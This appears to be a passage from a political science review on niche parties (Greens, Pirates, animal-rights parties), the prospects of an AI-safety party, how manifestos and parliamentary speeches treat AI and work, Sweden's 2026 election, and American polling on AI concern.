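| National income per head | +1.7 |
| Powers of regional governments | +1.5 |
| Share of electricity from nuclear power | +1.4 |
| Unemployment | −2.0 |
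| Seats per electoral district | −0.2 (not statistically significant) |

These effects are large for parties that average 2.4 per cent. People who feel economically secure may have more attention to spare for the environment. Regional elections let a small party win office and show that it can govern. Nuclear power gives voters something specific to oppose, and many Green parties grew out of protests against it.

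Still, nuclear power explains little of the difference in the Green vote between Germany and Denmark. In this model, each percentage point of nuclear electricity adds about 0.03 points to the Green vote. West Germany got 34 per cent of its electricity from reactors in 1988 and Denmark got none, which would account for about one point of the nearly seven-point gap. Competition on the left may account for some of the rest. Green parties did worse where the radical left was strong, and Danes who wanted green policies could also vote for the Red-Green Alliance, which Grant and Tilley exclude from their list of Green parties.

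When Grant and Tilley looked at changes within each country over time, income and nuclear power still predicted the Green vote, but unemployment and regional government did not. Regional powers change so slowly that this test could hardly have detected their effect. Unemployment changes a lot between elections, so the evidence that it hurts Green parties is weaker than it appears in the table.

### Ignoring, opposing or absorbing a new rival

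*Competition Between Unequals* (Meguid 2005) argues that a niche party's success depends heavily on what its larger rivals do. A mainstream party can ignore the newcomer's issue, which suggests to voters that the issue is unimportant. It can oppose the newcomer, which draws attention to the issue and makes the newcomer the obvious choice for voters who agree with it. Or it can adopt the newcomer's position, so that voters who want the policy can get it from a party more likely to govern.

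In this theory, even parties far from the newcomer can affect its vote. A conservative party that will never win green voters might attack the Greens loudly in the hope that the Greens will take votes from the Social Democrats. In the standard model of parties competing along a line, only the Greens' neighbours could affect their vote.

Meguid tested the theory on votes for green and radical right parties in 17 western European countries from 1970 to 2000. According to Grant and Tilley's summary, a niche party won about six percentage points more when both main parties opposed it, and substantially less when they ignored or accommodated it. However, the two main parties never jointly opposed the Greens in any election Meguid observed, so the six-point estimate is weak evidence of how Greens would fare if they did.

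Grant and Tilley repeated Meguid's test with more countries and later elections. They classified the largest centre-left and centre-right party in each country by its manifesto. A party counted as dismissive if it gave green issues less than 5 per cent of the text, or if its favourable and unfavourable statements roughly balanced. Otherwise it counted as accommodating or opposing the Greens, depending on which kind of statement was more common. They found no significant differences in the Green vote between the three strategies. The measure is crude because it counts praise for farmers or free markets as opposition to the Greens. Meguid had used other sources to correct some of her classifications.

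The age of the Green party may explain the disagreement, because most of the Greens in Meguid's study were young. In the 217 elections that a Green party contested, Grant and Tilley estimated the effect of accommodation by at least one main party as

change in the Green vote = −1.38 + 0.44 × n

where n is the number of national elections the Greens have contested. At n = 1 accommodation costs them 0.94 percentage points, at n = 3 it makes almost no difference, and at n = 6 it gains them 1.26 points. By then, a large party that talks about the environment may mostly remind people of an issue they associate with the Greens.

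The estimated harm to young parties is only weakly significant, but the change in the effect as parties age is much clearer. Survivorship bias is also a problem, because Green parties that contest a sixth election are those that larger rivals failed to eliminate earlier, and they may always have been harder to absorb.

Mainstream parties seem to recognise that emphasising an issue can help a rival that already owns it. Abou-Chadi (2014), in *Niche Party Success and Mainstream Party Policy Shifts*, compared mainstream parties' manifestos with their own earlier ones in 16 western European countries from 1980 to 2011. For each additional percentage point that Greens had won at the previous election, mainstream parties devoted 0.46 percentage points less of their next manifesto to environmental issues. But after radical right gains, they wrote more about immigration and took a harder line on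 it.

Abou-Chadi attributes the difference to the type of issue. Almost everyone wants a clean environment, so the environment is largely a valence issue, and Green parties have a strong reputation on it. In surveys from six countries, 42 per cent of people who considered the environment one of the two most important problems thought a Green party the most competent to handle it. Only 16 per cent of those most concerned about immigration said the same of a radical right party. A conservative party can therefore talk about immigration with less risk that voters who become concerned about it will switch to another party.

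An earlier study by Spoon, Hobolt and de Vries found the opposite, that mainstream parties wrote more about the environment when Greens did well. Abou-Chadi argues that this could reflect differences between countries, since a public that cares about nature is likely to produce both strong Greens and greener mainstream parties. Comparing each party only with itself removes that problem. Mainstream manifestos also gave environmental issues nearly 1.9 percentage points more space after Chernobyl, about enough to offset the loss expected from a four-point Green gain.

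### What new Dutch parties changed

A party that wins few votes may still succeed if it changes what other parties do. Otjes (2012), in *Imitating the newcomer*, points out that scholars have mostly measured new parties by votes and seats, although many small parties run mainly to influence larger ones. He studied parties that first entered the Dutch parliament after the Second World War, excluding mergers and renamed established parties. He compared how much attention established parties gave each newcomer's main issue in manifestos and parliamentary speeches before and after the newcomer arrived. He also used parliamentary votes to see whether the established parties' positions changed.

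Established parties generally gave a newcomer's issue more attention in parliament, but not in their manifestos. Otjes attributes this to the different rules of the two settings. A party can leave any subject that helps a rival out of its manifesto, but in parliament it has to join the debates that others start, or its rivals will define the issue without it. Newcomers had more effect in parliament if they were large, well organised and focused on their own issue. In manifestos, the established parties' election results mattered more, and those that had lost votes when the newcomer entered were more likely to change position.

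The Party for the Animals shows how a small party can get a response by being persistent. According to *The open society and its animals* (Vink, 2019), the Netherlands became the first country with members of parliament from a party mainly concerned with animal rights in 2006. The party won 1.8 per cent of the vote and two of the 150 seats. Its leader, Marianne Thieme, ended every speech in plenary debates by calling for an end to industrial farming. Otjes recounts that when the party proposed sixty motions in one budget debate, a member of another party announced that he was going home. The party also asked so many parliamentary questions that the agriculture ministry took on extra civil servants to answer them.

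Otjes concludes that the Party for the Animals drew the whole parliament's attention to agriculture, but that its manifesto had no such effect on other parties' manifestos. However, agriculture is a much broader subject than animal rights, and Otjes recognises that changes in farming might also have raised attention. In a later paper, *Is Animal Rights more than the Hobby Horse*, Otjes distinguishes two ways the party might have had influence: by persuading others, or by using its power over the parliamentary agenda. The party itself emphasises the agenda, describing parliamentary questions as a way to make ministers give an opinion on matters that would otherwise never come up.

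Many other new Dutch parties changed little. Two pensioners' parties entered parliament in 1994, but attention to health care had peaked before they arrived. A Christian pacifist party entered in 1982, after NATO's plan to station nuclear missiles had already divided the country. In these cases a dispute seems to have created the party. The anti-immigration Centrumpartij, which also entered in 1982, looks more like a cause of the attention to its issue. Immigration had already fallen from its peak, but parliament began to discuss it more only after the party arrived.

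Established parties also reacted to some new parties before the newcomers won seats. Otjes found that established parties' manifestos imitated a new party more before the election in which it broke through than after it. A credible threat to stand may therefore influence established parties in a way that winning a seat does not, although growing public concern might explain both the imitation and the new party's rise.

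Otjes chose the Netherlands because its politics are so open that new parties should have influence there if they have it anywhere. If even Dutch parties rarely revise their manifestos in response to a newcomer, parties elsewhere are unlikely to do so. The response in parliament may not carry over to countries that control debates more strictly. *Party Politics for Animal Advocacy* reports that animal parties elsewhere typically win between 0 and 3 per cent of the vote. It also finds that small policy gains, such as bans on particular kinds of hunting, are quite common, and that animal parties' effect on other parties is probably positive but very hard to measure.

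### Why people vote for new parties

If neglected issues create new parties, those parties should attract voters whose main concern the other parties ignored. Dutch election surveys, which cover almost 10,000 voters at eight elections from 1989 to 2017, support this only modestly. The average voter had about a 2.5 per cent chance of choosing a party that had never sat in parliament. The chance rose to 3.1 per cent if the nearest established party was one standard deviation further than average from the voter on the left–right scale. It rose to 3.0 per cent if established parties gave the voter's most important issue about 3 per cent of their manifestos, instead of the usual 8 per cent. Distrust of politicians had a larger effect, raising the chance from 2.3 to 3.9 per cent.

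Ideological distance looks much more important when the comparison includes the new party's own position. In three of the elections, voters placed five of the more successful new parties on the left–right scale. Voters who placed an established party closer to themselves than the new party by more than a quarter of the scale had a 3.6 per cent chance of voting for a new party, compared with 11.4 per cent for those who saw the two as about equally close. A similar increase in the new party's relative attention to the voter's main issue raised the chance only from 6.5 to 7.5 per cent.

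Cause and effect are uncertain here, because a new party's campaign may itself make people distrust politicians, and people may exaggerate their distance from parties they have decided to reject. The main result on distance still held when experts, instead of the voters, judged the established parties' positions. This result weakens the idea that a party can succeed simply by finding an issue nobody else discusses. Even voters who saw a new and an established party as equally close to their own views usually preferred the established one, presumably because they knew more about what it would do.

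### The rise and decline of the Pirate parties

The Pirate parties come closest to being technology parties. Their main concerns were copyright, privacy and freedom on the internet, so they opposed controls on a technology more often than the technology itself. Rick Falkvinge, a Swedish entrepreneur, founded the first one in January 2006. It won 0.6 per cent of the vote in that year's national election. In April 2009 a Swedish court convicted four men who had run or financed The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing website, and thousands of people joined the party within days. Two months later it won 7.1 per cent of the Swedish vote for the European Parliament. At the next national election, in 2010, it won less than 1 per cent.

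Germany's Pirate Party had more success but declined just as quickly. It won 8.9 per cent of the vote in Berlin's 2011 state election and entered three more state parliaments in 2012. That year many Europeans protested against ACTA, an international agreement on counterfeiting and copyright that critics thought would lead to policing of the internet. The European Parliament rejected it in July by 478 votes to 39, the result the Pirates wanted, but this left them with one less issue to campaign on. Meanwhile, they quarrelled in public over their leadership and their positions on other issues.

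In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed that the United States and its allies were collecting internet data in bulk. The revelations suited the Pirates' cause well, yet the party won only 2.2 per cent in the German federal election three months later. By 2017 it had lost all its state seats. Public attention to the issue was evidently not enough for a party that many voters no longer considered competent, and larger parties could also object to surveillance.

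Pirate parties lasted longer where they offered more than internet policy. In Iceland they attracted people angry about political corruption and won 14.5 per cent of the vote in 2016, though they lost their last seats in 2024. The Czech Pirates also campaigned on housing and open government, won 10.8 per cent in 2017 and joined a coalition government in 2021. Both parties reached a wider group of dissatisfied voters, which fits the Dutch evidence on distrust. Their success is therefore poor evidence that voters want a party about technology.

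The Pirates' influence may have depended partly on people outside the party. *Niche Parties and Social Movements* uses interviews with movement and party leaders in Sweden and Germany to explain how Green and Pirate parties' programmes came to match movements' demands. A movement could threaten to withhold votes, its members could also be active in the party, and party leaders might look to it for ideas.

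### What 3 per cent of the vote is worth

Grant and Tilley found that electoral systems have little effect on how many people vote Green, but they greatly affect how many seats those votes win. A party about a new technology that won 3 per cent of the vote in every constituency would win no seats under first-past-the-post, but could win about 3 per cent of them under proportional representation if the legal threshold were low enough.

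The Netherlands fills its 150 seats in proportion to the national vote, so a party with 3 per cent of the vote, equivalent to 4.5 seats, would win four or perhaps five, depending on how the leftover seats are allocated. It would need only about 0.67 per cent to win one seat. In Germany, 3 per cent of the 630 seats would be about 19, but a party normally needs 5 per cent of the vote to receive any. It could also qualify by coming first in three local constituencies, but a party with 3 per cent support spread evenly across the country could not do this.

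Under American plurality rules, the party would almost certainly win none of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives. To come first in a district with 3 per cent, it would need at least 33 rivals, each with a smaller share. The same support would give the Dutch party the right to question ministers every week, while the American party could at most affect which of its larger rivals won.

### Parties about AI

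AI has already appeared in party politics, but often as a campaign tool. Neither Denmark's Synthetic Party nor Japan's Team Mirai, for example, exists to reduce catastrophic AI risk. An artists' collective and a technology non-profit launched the Synthetic Party in 2022 and used AI to write its programme from those of Danish micro-parties since 1970. According to TRT World, its proposals included a basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than double the average salary. The party needed 20,182 signatures to stand for parliament and at that point had four. Team Mirai is a more serious competitor. The AI engineer Takahiro Anno founded it in 2025 to modernise politics with software, and it won a seat in the upper house that July.

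It is harder to establish whether a party founded on AI risk has ever contested an election. The statistical studies above cover no elections after 2017, which is too early to help much. Denmark alone has had more than 230 micro-parties, so a small AI-safety party could have stood somewhere without much notice.

Supporters of an American AI-safety party argue that competition between AI companies makes voluntary caution unreliable, and that safety lobbyists cannot match the industry's money. They hope a party would educate officials, make its views respectable and press the Democrats and Republicans to adopt them, though they do not expect it to win a national election soon. Jill Stein of the Green Party campaigned for a "Green New Deal" in 2012, seven years before prominent Democrats proposed one. Ross Perot's campaigns of the 1990s helped make trade and the federal deficit larger issues.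 In 2024 Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was polling at about 5 per cent when he withdrew and endorsed Donald Trump, who later made him health secretary.

These examples are encouraging but selective. Perot, a billionaire, won 18.9 per cent of the vote in 1992 but no votes in the electoral college, which chooses the president. Kennedy had one of the best-known names in American politics. Stein's campaign may have made little difference, because the Democrats had many environmentalists of their own.

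Supporters also argue that small parties spend less for each vote they win. In presidential elections from 2004 to 2024, third-party campaigns spent about $6 million per percentage point of the vote, compared with $10.5 million for all campaigns, not adjusted for inflation. But the first few points may be much easier to win than later ones, and large parties spend heavily on small numbers of voters in the states that decide the election. Winning votes at low cost is also of limited use if it brings the party no power.

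The main objection to an AI safety party is that almost nobody votes on AI alone, so the party would need positions on other issues. Its supporters accept this and propose a centrist party with AI safety among its core goals. But each added position could drive some people away, as happened to the Prohibition Party. A centrist programme might also put the party close to existing politicians on the left–right scale, where the Dutch surveys suggest that new parties have the least to offer.

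Another objection is that if enough people wanted an AI-safety party, an existing party would have more than enough support to adopt its policy. Supporters reply that primaries favour candidates who please a party's most committed voters, which makes it hard for newcomers to gain influence from inside. That is a real obstacle, but a third-party candidate faces a harder one in the general election. She might also help elect whichever large-party candidate is worse on AI, much as St. John may have helped the wets in 1884.

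Grant and Tilley's results suggest that a young party is most likely to lose votes when a larger one adopts its issue. Whether that would count as failure depends on what the founders want. People who care mainly about AI policy might welcome it, provided the larger party kept prioritizing the issue after the smaller one disappeared.

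## What party manifestos and parliamentary speeches say about digital technology and AI

A large party that took up AI risk would probably raise it in its manifesto and in parliament. Political scientists have analysed what parties wrote about digital technology in elections since 2010, and what politicians said about AI and work from 2023. They find that AI is getting more attention, but mostly as something to invest in.

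### How researchers turn text into numbers

Researchers usually measure a party's attention to a subject by the share of a text that deals with it. To measure position, they also sort the relevant sentences by what the party wants. Suppose 40 of a manifesto's 2,000 sentences are about AI, and 24 of those call for restrictions and 8 for faster adoption. AI then takes up 2 per cent of the manifesto, and the party's position is (24 − 8) / 40 = 0.4, on a scale from −1 if every sentence on AI calls for faster adoption to 1 if every one calls for restrictions. A party whose manifesto had a single sentence on AI, calling for a ban, would score 1 on position while giving the subject almost no attention.

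König and Siewert identified 571 sentences on digital policy in German parties' manifestos for the 2013 federal election, 831 in 2017 and 1,389 in 2021. Some of this increase could reflect longer manifestos, which makes raw counts harder to interpret than shares of the text.

People have traditionally sorted the text, which limits how much a study can cover, but language models now do some of this work. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026), a study of environmental policy in the 2024 European elections, used three models from different companies to score sentences. Using several models shows where they disagree, but they may also share the same mistakes.

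### Why parties wrote about digitisation

Digitisation, the spread of digital technology through the economy and government, was a marginal issue at elections in the 2010s. A party that wrote about it in its manifesto had less space for subjects that voters cared about more. König and Wenzelburger (2019), in *Why parties take up digitization in their manifestos*, examined why some parties in eight western European countries did so anyway between 2010 and 2018.

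They found that a party wrote more about digitisation when it had a policy record in government, which made it easier to claim competence; when it had more to lose if things stayed as they were; or when the subject fit well with the rest of its programme. A good fit let the party use digitisation to talk about something it already cared about, such as economic growth or efficient public services. In 2021, for example, Germany's liberal Free Democrats applied ordinary liberal economic policy to digitisation by proposing "digital freedom zones" with tax incentives for research and fewer regulations.

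This need not contradict Hobolt and de Vries's finding about parties that had never governed, because that finding concerned how far parties stood apart from the mainstream. Hardly anyone opposes faster internet connections, so a party probably gains more on digitisation by looking competent than by disagreeing.

Outsider parties still had some influence. *On digital front-runners and late-comers* (Siewert and König, 2019) found that in German state elections from 2010 to 2018, other parties emphasised digitisation more after the Pirate Party did well, especially the parties closest to it ideologically. By contrast, mainstream parties wrote less about the environment after Green gains, according to Abou-Chadi. The Pirates lacked the Greens' long-established reputation, so larger parties may have thought they could still take over the digital issue. Growing public interest in the internet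 could also explain both the Pirates' success and the other parties' response.

Siewert and König also found that parties with more resources paid more attention to digitisation, and that parties emphasised it most in states with a middling level of digital modernisation. Perhaps parties had less left to promise in the most advanced states and more urgent problems to address in the least advanced.

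These results suggest that parties may be reluctant to take up catastrophic AI risk. A party can promise broadband to almost everyone, but a pause in AI development has obvious drawbacks and fits badly into a programme for growth. Few parties have a record in government on the subject either. A pause would fit better with a party that already campaigns for precaution about technology, as many Greens do.

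Digitisation was also probably never a single issue. Helmer notes in *Is Digitalisation an Issue in Party Competition?* that its content changes greatly between elections. Broadband access and the digital divide have given way to platform regulation and AI development. Parties can ignore such topics, treat them as part of an established issue like the economy, or combine them into a new issue called digital policy. A party that promises broadband at one election and AI investment at the next may score highly on attention to digitisation both times without sticking to any particular cause.

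### AI and work in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg provide the broadest evidence on AI so far. They collected 1,514,950 speeches, excluding procedural remarks, given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The parliaments include those of Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, the United States and much of Europe. They are not a random sample, because Chueri and Törnberg chose countries whose official records let them identify individual speeches and speakers.

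The researchers found the relevant speeches in two stages. They searched in each language for terms connected with AI, automation and algorithms, which produced 19,411 speeches. They kept this search broad because they could remove false hits later but could not recover missed speeches. They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, to classify each speech in its original language by whether it connected the technology to work. This left 5,317 speeches.

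The model also recorded whether the speaker described AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity, or both, and what the speaker wanted done about it. Chueri and Törnberg did not tell the model the speaker's party, to make it less likely to rely on party stereotypes.

To validate the method, the lead human coder labelled 538 speeches. The model's classification of whether a speech concerned AI and work matched the coder's in 97.8 per cent of cases. The model found 95.7 per cent of the speeches the coder considered relevant, and the coder considered 96.9 per cent of the model's selections relevant. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.947. A second person coded 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and kappa fell to 0.679. The model's labels for threats, opportunities and responses also matched the human labels well, scoring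 between 0.83 and 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken labels.

To compare families of parties, Chueri and Törnberg used a statistical model that can be written in simplified form as

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + year + family + country + party

Here p is the probability that a relevant speech has some feature, such as describing AI as a threat, and a is a constant. The country term accounts for differences between countries, such as politicians in Spain talking about threats more than politicians in Canada do. The party term accounts for differences between individual parties and the rest of their family. The family term measures how party families, such as conservatives and greens, typically differ in the same country and year.

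### More speeches, but no owner

The share of speeches that mentioned AI or related technologies rose from 1.06 per cent in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in the first four months of 2026. The proportion of these speeches connected to work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. The share of all speeches that dealt with AI and work therefore roughly tripled, from about 0.19 to 0.57 per cent. The share on all other aspects of AI combined, from policing to loss of control, grew much more slowly, from about 0.87 to 1.13 per cent.

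No party family clearly devoted more of its speeches to AI and work than the others. Liberal parties devoted the largest share and green and radical left parties the smallest, but the margins of error overlap so much that the order may be due to chance. Speeches don't measure issue ownership among voters, but voters would have little reason to associate AI with one party if all parties mention it about equally often.

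It matters that no party owns the issue of AI, because the parties most critical of it are not trying harder than others to put it on the agenda. Parties differ mainly in what they say about it. About nine in ten radical left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work, and fewer than one in three described it as an opportunity. Among liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical right parties, 80 to 86 per cent of such speeches described it as an opportunity and about a third described it as a threat. The shares can add up to more than 100 per cent because many speakers mentioned both. Greens mentioned threats more often than opportunities, and social democrats mentioned the two about equally often.

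Chueri and Törnberg sorted the responses speakers wanted into four types. One speech could contain two responses, so the percentages below are shares of all responses mentioned.

| Response | Share of mentions (%) | Most common topic |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2 | Growth and national investment |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8 | Copyright, creative work and media |
| Training | 20.6 | Retraining employees |
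| Compensation | 2.3 | Income support |

The radical left most often proposed regulation. Greens divided about equally between regulation and enablement, while every other party family preferred enablement. Social democrats' response seems to depend on how they describe the technology. When they describe a threat to workers, they usually propose regulation, and when they describe an opportunity, they overwhelmingly propose investment. Training was about equally popular in all party families, probably because it suits parties that want faster adoption as well as those that want to protect workers from it.

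The radical right's enthusiasm is surprising because earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for radical right parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that these parties find it easier to talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind than about workplace regulation. If so, a party may not oppose a technology even when the party's voters are exposed to its harms.

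A high score for threat or regulation doesn't necessarily mean that a party wants to slow the technology down, because both categories are broad. Copyright and related protections made up 36 per cent of the regulation category, and safeguards against job losses another 27 per cent. About 15 per cent of the material on threats concerned the danger of falling behind in the AI economy, which is an argument for more AI.

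### Governments sound more optimistic

Parties in government were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to mention AI and work, to describe AI as an opportunity and to favour investment. Opposition parties talked more about threats and regulation. These differences remained after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for party family, country and year, but they were smaller than the differences between the radical left and most other families.

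This resembles the history of nuclear power, in which the French Socialists supported protesters until they took office. Ministers are responsible for economic growth and for buying technology for public services, so they have reason to present AI as useful and manageable. But Chueri and Törnberg compared parties in government with other parties and did not follow the same parties as they entered office, so they can't tell whether governing changed any party's views.

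### What the study leaves out

Chueri and Törnberg coded speeches about AI and work, so their results can't show whether parties discuss catastrophic AI risk. They set aside 14,094 speeches from their first search that did not concern this topic. Any warnings about loss of control are probably mostly among those speeches, and another researcher could use the same method to find them. Even if all 14,094 were about catastrophe, they would make up less than 1 per cent of all the speeches collected.

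The study also can't establish that parties fail to represent the public, because the surveys that find support for slowing or regulating AI cover different countries and periods than the speeches do.

### AI in the 2024 European elections

A study by Anne Goldmann and Kristina Weissenbach, summarised in CAIS's *New Issue, Old Topics?* (2025), examined manifestos for the 2024 European elections from European parties and from national parties in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland, along with interviews with members of the European Parliament. It found that AI was not a prominent campaign issue, even though the EU had just agreed on its AI Act. Parties on the left concentrated on regulation and effects on society, and parties on the right on economic opportunities. Parties broadly agreed that AI should be ethical, transparent and centred on people.

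Such agreement is largely about valence, because no party campaigns for unethical AI. The German manifestos, which HIIG's *European elections and digital policy* (2024) goes through party by party, show how parties gave these general aims their own emphasis:

- The Social Democrats wanted AI to follow "European values", which they did not define, and linked it to employees' rights.
- The Christian Democrats warned that new regulation must not stifle innovation.
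- The Greens connected AI to human rights and called for assessment of its consequences.
- The Free Democrats wanted Europe to be a centre of "unbureaucratic AI".
- The far-right AfD wrote little about digital policy and mainly used it to oppose a digital euro.

None of the positions HIIG describes concerns loss of human control. But HIIG covered only selected features of each programme, so a party could have mentioned the danger elsewhere. The Greens' interest in assessing technology might also cover it, but voters would have had to guess whether it did.

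### Sweden's 2026 election

By September 2026, when Sweden held a parliamentary election, warnings about losing control of AI were much more prominent. In *AI-revolutionen kräver mer än politikersvar*, published four days before the vote, the journalist Arpi (2026) called it Sweden's first AI election and said nobody had noticed. Arpi complained that whenever loss of control came up, the debate soon turned into a dispute about conditions for business, and that Swedish politicians wanted to speed AI up while the AI companies themselves were asking to slow it down.

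The eight parties in the Riksdag had plans for using AI. *Tech Election*, a comparison by the Swedish technology industry association TechSverige, found that all eight had concrete proposals on the electricity supply that data centres and industry need. The Social Democrats proposed spending 300 million kronor on AI and other new technologies. The Centre Party wanted a national AI centre and large-scale use of AI in government agencies. But TechSverige chose questions of interest to its members, and none was about catastrophic risk, so the comparison can't show that the parties had nothing to say about it.

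While the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Sweden's public broadcaster, SVT, asked the country's parties whether AI needed regulation and published their answers in *Så tycker partierna om AI-utvecklingen*. The Social Democrats said yes, if the technology could act uncontrollably and endanger people. The Sweden Democrats, a radical right party, thought it hasty to regulate AI in general without a concrete problem. The Greens said nobody knew where the rapid development was heading.

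Ali Elmi and two other Green members of the Riksdag made a more detailed proposal in its 2025–26 session. Their motion, *För en säker och hållbar AI*, cited warnings by the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark. It called for independent safety reviews of the most powerful AI systems and an emergency off-switch, comparing these to the precautions people expect of aircraft and nuclear power stations. These demands are specific enough for a rival to oppose, unlike a general statement about human control. But it was a private members' motion, which does not commit the party. Three of its eight demands were about the environment, including renewable energy for data centres, and another combined safety with energy efficiency. The Greens could fit AI safety into their programme in this way, but it would have to compete with their older concerns.

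Sweden also had a party founded specifically to address AI risk. RegleraAI.nu ("regulate AI now") warned voters that the 2026 election might be Sweden's last. It called for an international ban on developing superintelligence, a global pause in reckless AI development and a Swedish institute to test new systems. Its leaders included Axel Wennström, an AI safety engineer in San Francisco, and Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics. The party described itself as a single-issue party without links to existing parties, and asked volunteers to help distribute its ballot papers.

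RegleraAI.nu had to compete for attention with many other parties, as a record 165 had registered for the Riksdag election, according to 8 Sidor's *Många partier att rösta på* (2026). Valmyndigheten's official *Results of the 2026 elections to the Riksdag* (2026) shows that all the parties outside the Riksdag together won 1.58 per cent of the vote. That is a little over 100,000 votes, or fewer than 700 per party on average, so RegleraAI.nu can't have come near the 4 per cent that a party normally needs to enter the Riksdag. The result is weak evidence of how many Swedes shared its fears, since many voters had probably never heard of it and others would not have wanted to waste a vote. RegleraAI.nu has a clear position and puts it above everything else, but it would need to keep contesting elections to become a party home for voters who share its concerns.

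Official attention to AI increased after the election. The government that took office around the start of December gave special responsibility for AI to the industry minister, Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist. She called AI the government's most important issue, on a level with cutting emissions, according to Cavling, in *Nya näringsministern*. She is one of four party leaders in the coalition, which consists of the Moderates, the Centre Party, the Christian Democrats and the Liberals (Fakti.bg, *Kristersson presents government with a female majority*). A party leader's interest could make AI a priority across the government, but putting AI in the industry ministry also makes it natural to treat it as a matter of growth. Calling AI important also does not commit the Centre Party to any particular limit on its development.

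### A new line of conflict, or left and right again

In *AI in party competition* (2025), König asks whether AI fits into existing patterns of political conflict or departs from them, and whether it is a distinct issue at all, since it affects so many established policy areas.

The manifestos and speeches mostly support the view that parties absorb AI into existing conflicts. Goldmann and Weissenbach concluded that AI reinforced the ideological divides of the 2024 European elections. The parties in the 33 parliaments also line up largely as expected, with the radical left at one end and the mainstream right at the other. In the United States, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two prominent left-wing politicians, proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres.

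Chueri and Törnberg nevertheless think parties are arguing about something new. Earlier researchers on automation expected parties to disagree over how to compensate people who lost their jobs. Instead, parties disagree over whether the state should speed up or restrain the technology, which Chueri and Törnberg call the enablement–regulation axis. They seem right that the subject of the argument is new, but parties can argue about a new subject without forming new alliances. If a party's place on the left–right scale usually predicts its position on AI and work, voters would not need a new party to express most of their views on the subject.

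Catastrophic risk may turn out differently. Arpi argues that AI does not follow national borders or the left-right divide, and loss of control would threaten both business owners and union members. Researchers could test this by checking whether parties that agree on taxes and public spending disagree about pausing AI development, or are divided internally over it. The Swedish statements are too few to settle the question. The Social Democrats and the Greens expressed more concern than the Sweden Democrats, which looks like a left-right split, but a short answer to a journalist is weak evidence of what a party would do in office.

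If parties treat catastrophic risk as part of the conflict over AI and work, the radical left is most likely to take it up, and radical left parties rarely lead governments. Right-wing voters who fear losing control of AI would then have to support a party they disagree with on most other issues. If catastrophic risk instead divides parties internally, their leaders may avoid it altogether.

*Bred samlingsregering mot AI-hoten* (Hådén, 2026) calls for cooperation between Sweden's political blocs. Hådén wrote it on 4 December 2026 on behalf of Pause AI Sweden, a movement for a halt to dangerous AI development. Cooperation could keep AI safety from becoming one side's cause, and a law that both sides supported would be harder to repeal. But if all the large parties adopted the same cautious compromise, voters who wanted a pause could vote only for a party like RegleraAI.nu.

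## What surveys show about voters, parties and AI

Politicians in most of the 33 parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied talked about AI mainly as something to invest in. That leaves voters unrepresented only if many of them want something else. Most surveys that cover both AI and political parties are American. They suggest that many people do want something else, although the answers depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question.

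### Concern about AI has changed sides

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned, from figures Pew Research Center (2026) published after its June survey. Pew counts independents with the party they lean towards.

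| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 |

Concern about AI jumped in both parties between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT made the technology familiar. After that the national figure hardly moved, but Republicans became less concerned and Democrats more. Nearly all of this change was among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It changed little among moderates in both parties.

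This could be the beginning of partisan polarisation. It also shows why Atkinson distinguishes a divided public from divided parties, since overall public concern was the same in 2026 as in 2023. But the gap between the parties' supporters, now seven points, is still smaller than in 2021, when it was 14 points and Republicans were the more worried side.

One possible reason for the change is that people judge AI partly by who is in charge of it. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a survey from March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, in which 54 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats trusted the European Union to do so (54 per cent), compared with 33 per cent of Republicans. Trump's return can't be the whole explanation,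 because Republican concern had already slipped by 2024, while Joe Biden was president.

AI companies have acquired political reputations too. In the annual Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Washington Times, 2026). Anthropic, which the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using, had a gap of only one point. This fits the idea that people judge a company by its political allies and opponents, but a poll can't rule out other causes. Experiments on party cues are better suited to that.

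Pew's main question is about daily life, and people may answer it with chatbots in schools or fake videos in mind, so the results show very little about their views on catastrophic risk. Pew also asked about jobs, and the partisan pattern changed in the same direction. In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 58 per cent of Democrats expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026, 68 per cent of Republicans and 75 per cent of Democrats did.

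Other polls suggest that opinion of AI worsened in 2026, although Pew's national figure did not. In a Gallup and Bentley University poll reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly four in ten adults said AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. Attitudes had been improving for two years before that.

### Speed and human control

A September 2026 poll is closer to the argument about dangerous AI. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked American adults about the pace of AI development and what the government should do about it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) presents the results, and the Associated Press gives more detail. Of those polled, 64 per cent said the pace was "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats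 said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

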